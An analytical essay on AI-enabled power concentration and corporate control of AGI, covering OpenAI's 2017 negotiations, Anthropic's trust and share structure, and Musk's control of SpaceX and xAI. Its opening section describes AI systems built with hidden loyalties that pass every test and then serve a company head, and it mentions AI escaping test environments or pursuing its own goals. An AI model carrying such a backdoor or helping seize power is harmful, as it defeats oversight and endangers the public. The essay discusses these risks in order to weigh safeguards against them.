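The head of an AI company could instead build systems with a hidden loyalty. They would serve customers faithfully and pass every test, then switch to serving the head of the company when it mattered. If the army had installed them in its weapons, that person could then control the weapons. AI systems that helped design their successors could also pass the loyalty on, so someone might need access to the training process only once.

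The last route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have sole use of a system much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing weapons. They could run a huge number of copies instead of hiring a large staff who might object or talk to the press. Of the three routes, this is the closest to what Sutskever and Brockman feared in 2017.

A company's employees would lose their leverage in the same way. A ruler who no longer depended on people would be very hard to remove, because AI systems don't go on strike or grow old, and copies of them could watch everyone who might organise a revolt.

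There are good replies to all this. The danger is much smaller while AI systems still need human colleagues, especially for physical work. Rival companies and governments with similarly capable systems could fight back. A plotter might also fail to make the AI obey, and then the coup would fail. But this last possibility isn't very comforting, because a plotter who had replaced people with AI would have removed those best placed to stop a system pursuing its own goals.

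No one can reliably estimate the risk, but the mechanisms are plausible enough to matter. In 2017 the founders were thinking about whoever led the company, but Davidson and his colleagues' argument applies equally to a head of state, or to an engineer who can alter a model's training without anyone checking.

### The case for letting one person decide

A board may take days to meet, and an AI system that has broken out of its test environment can do a lot of damage in an hour. Shared decisions can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Sutskever complained of this even while he was trying to remove Altman as chief executive. He wrote in his memo that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said in the deposition that Altman should have rejected the demands outright.

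The United States lets the president order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, on the grounds that the decision may have to be made quickly. If a democracy allows one person that much power, a ban on one-person control of AGI may seem too strict.

But the president holds the office for a fixed term, and Congress can end it early. The power also exists for situations that might leave only minutes to respond. Decisions about training a larger model, releasing it or selling it to an army can normally wait a few days. When a company does need to act fast, it is usually to stop something. It can let any of several people halt a system immediately and require more of them to agree before it restarts. If an emergency called for more than a halt, the chief executive could act alone and answer for it afterwards. None of this requires absolute control, and Sutskever and Brockman were willing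 to have Musk as chief executive.

Other critics of boards argue that limits on paper don't work. OpenAI's directors had every legal power they needed in 2023 and still lost. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, who said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. She also worried that people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards would be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Formal checks that nobody uses may even do harm if they persuade regulators that there is no need to intervene.

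This is a strong objection to relying on boards, but it doesn't help the case for a single ruler, who would face the same temptation with less scrutiny.

### Sharing control without sharing the technology

Musk's unnamed correspondent raised another objection in January 2016, that spreading AI widely could itself be dangerous. In his reply, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever sets out three assumptions behind this objection: AI would improve too quickly for anyone to react (a "hard takeoff"), safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI, and someone unscrupulous would have an overwhelming amount of hardware. If all three were true, publishing everything would give that person the knowledge they lacked to build unsafe AI.

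Sutskever, the research director, still thought that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term, but even in OpenAI's first weeks he was defending openness partly as a way to hire people.

Brockman's answer that March was that many agents of similar ability could restrain one bad actor. This works only where defence is about as easy as attack. A thousand honest owners of an AI that can design viruses might not be able to stop one dishonest owner from releasing a virus.

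This is a good objection to Musk's and Altman's early hopes of spreading AI as widely as possible. It doesn't refute the 2017 principle, which is about how many people must agree to a decision, not how many have the technology. One laboratory can keep a dangerous model locked up and still require several people's consent to use it. Altman's October 2015 proposal of a "second key" worked this way. But secrecy, even for good reasons, makes it harder for outsiders to know what the people with the keys are doing.

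### Rule by a few people, a company or a state

The principle's bigger gap is that it still permits rule by a small group. In the principle's defence, a group is harder to hold together because any member can refuse, resign or tell the newspapers, whereas under one-person rule nobody inside has the power to refuse. A ban on one-person control is also clear enough to write into a contract, while people can keep arguing about when power is "unduly" concentrated. But members' power to refuse protects the public only if at least one of them cares about the public. A united group can also later hand its power to one member.

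Government ownership is one alternative, and Brockman's 2017 outline listed a "government project" as a possible later stage. An elected government has a better claim to decide for everyone than five businessmen do, but a government with the only AGI would be well placed to replace its soldiers and officials with obedient machines. Elections and courts restrain a president partly because officials will obey a judge and refuse an illegal order. If AI systems did the officials' work and obeyed only the president, a court ruling might have no effect.

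The principle is right as a minimum, but too narrow. A better rule would also require that people outside the group in control, whether a company or a government, be able to find out what it is doing and block it.

### What each remedy could stop

Several remedies could help to secure the principle, and they work against different threats. The table assumes that each is competently run.

| Remedy | One leader overruling everyone else in a company | A company's leaders acting together | A hidden loyalty in an AI system | A head of government seizing power |
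|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes spread among several directors | Yes, if they are well informed | No | No | No |
| A trust that elects directors | Yes, if the trustees are willing to act | Partly | No | No |
| Outside audit | Can expose it, but not stop it | Can expose it, but not stop it | Sometimes | Only with access to the government's systems |
| Public regulation | Yes | Yes | Only if the law requires good tests | No, if that leader controls the regulator |
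| AI systems that refuse to help with a coup | Only if it amounts to a seizure of power | Yes, unless they can retrain the systems | No, if the loyalty overrides the refusal | Yes, unless the government can retrain the systems |

Dividing the votes among more people is easy, and it would have addressed Musk's terms in 2017. But it doesn't help when directors don't know what is happening, which was the problem in 2023. An outside auditor could have told OpenAI's board whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through its safety review, so the directors wouldn't have had to depend on a colleague's screenshots.

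Davidson and his colleagues also wanted audits to look for hidden loyalties. This is much harder than checking who can change a model's training and whether anyone can do it alone, because a system might act against its users only in a situation that no test reproduces. In either case, auditors can only report their findings, and someone with votes or legal authority has to act on them.

Regulation can restrain a company even when its leaders all agree. It can also bind every competitor, so that being careful doesn't put a company behind. The penalties have to be large enough for companies to notice, and California's are not. But regulators work for a government, and the government may be the danger. Davidson and his colleagues recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty couldn't spread through all those systems.

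Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including their own executives, seize power illegally. This would restore some of the resistance that soldiers and officials used to provide. But anyone who controls the training can remove the refusal, so no one should be able to change the training without other people's consent. A system may also misjudge an order and, for example, refuse to carry out a lawful emergency measure. Developers can limit the harm from such mistakes by training the system to decline and report the request, and never to resist being switched off.

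### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its main safeguard against its leaders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no equity and are independent of the company's managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The trust has seats for five trustees and can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Musk also asked for four board seats at OpenAI in 2017, but at Anthropic several people with no money at stake must choose those four directors together.

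The seven founders control the other three seats. They jointly own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more stock can't dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the last founder can't end up with it alone.

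KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' share is gone. This would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the whole board quickly. It is a much better plan for succession than Musk's reported remark about his children.

The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that for one designated seat of the trust's four, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust appoints a director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. In a serious quarrel, the trust could therefore count on only three of the seven board seats, and the employees might decide who got the fourth. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, they would have a formal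 vote, though they too may be thinking about the value of their shares.

One of the trust's seats on the board was also empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, two of them Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the company's rules early that month, the chief executive broke ties. Anthropic may have changed this before it went public. If it didn't, Dario Amodei could have decided any tied vote until the trust filled the seat.

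The founders helped to pick the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but outsiders can't check how large that majority must be. Relying on the character of five people is safer than relying on one man's, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that it is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

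It is also unclear who would stop the release of a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to halt company decisions. But Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on a release. The published terms clearly let the trust replace directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to block a single release, which OpenAI's safety committee can simply refuse.

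Anthropic passes the 2017 test, since neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei can outvote everyone else. It does less well on the broader rule, because public shareholders can't normally outvote the founders and trustees, who together number about a dozen. People who don't own shares have no vote.

### Musk's control of SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. In June, just before the company's planned listing, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he would hold more than 82% of the votes afterwards.

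He can also keep his jobs as long as he likes. According to Wang and Binnie (2026), SpaceX told investors that only holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, could remove him as chief executive, chairman or board member, and that he would control those shares. A letter objecting to the plan pointed out that he could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026).

Musk has more control over SpaceX than his OpenAI co-founders refused him in 2017. He expected then that OpenAI's board would grow until he no longer controlled it, but nothing in SpaceX's terms indicates that he will lose control in a similar way. He could lose it by selling enough of his Class B shares, but he would decide whether to sell them.

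In court Musk defended his 2017 terms by saying he was providing almost all the money. That argument is weaker at SpaceX, where Fortune put his share of the equity at 42% in May. Other people would bear more than half the financial risk but have less than a fifth of the votes. He can still say, as he did about OpenAI, that he needs control to keep the company going in the right direction.

None of this makes Musk a dictator over AGI, because xAI has strong competitors, its staff can leave, and he has to obey the law. But if xAI built AGI first, nobody inside the company could overrule him. xAI now fails the standard Musk set in April 2016, that no one person should control AI.

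Musk also has some influence over a rival, Anthropic, which had a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic's trustees have no say over whether SpaceX renews it. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers in a similar way in 2023, and a company's voting rules cannot remove that kind of pressure.

### Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI

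Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive the following year. When Musk's lawyer asked him in the deposition why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He said the company's purpose was "a new and different kind of research". He did not mention who would control the results in either answer.

The company is private and doesn't have to publish who holds its votes. No known public document shows who could dismiss Sutskever or stop him from using what he builds. He may have accepted strict limits without announcing them. But in 2017 he offered to make himself "easily firable", and he argued that founders should settle control early, before success makes it urgent. If he has followed his own advice, he could show it by publishing the rules.

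Of the four men in the negotiation, only Altman runs an AI company under published rules that let other people dismiss him, though some of those rules exist because of the two attorneys general.
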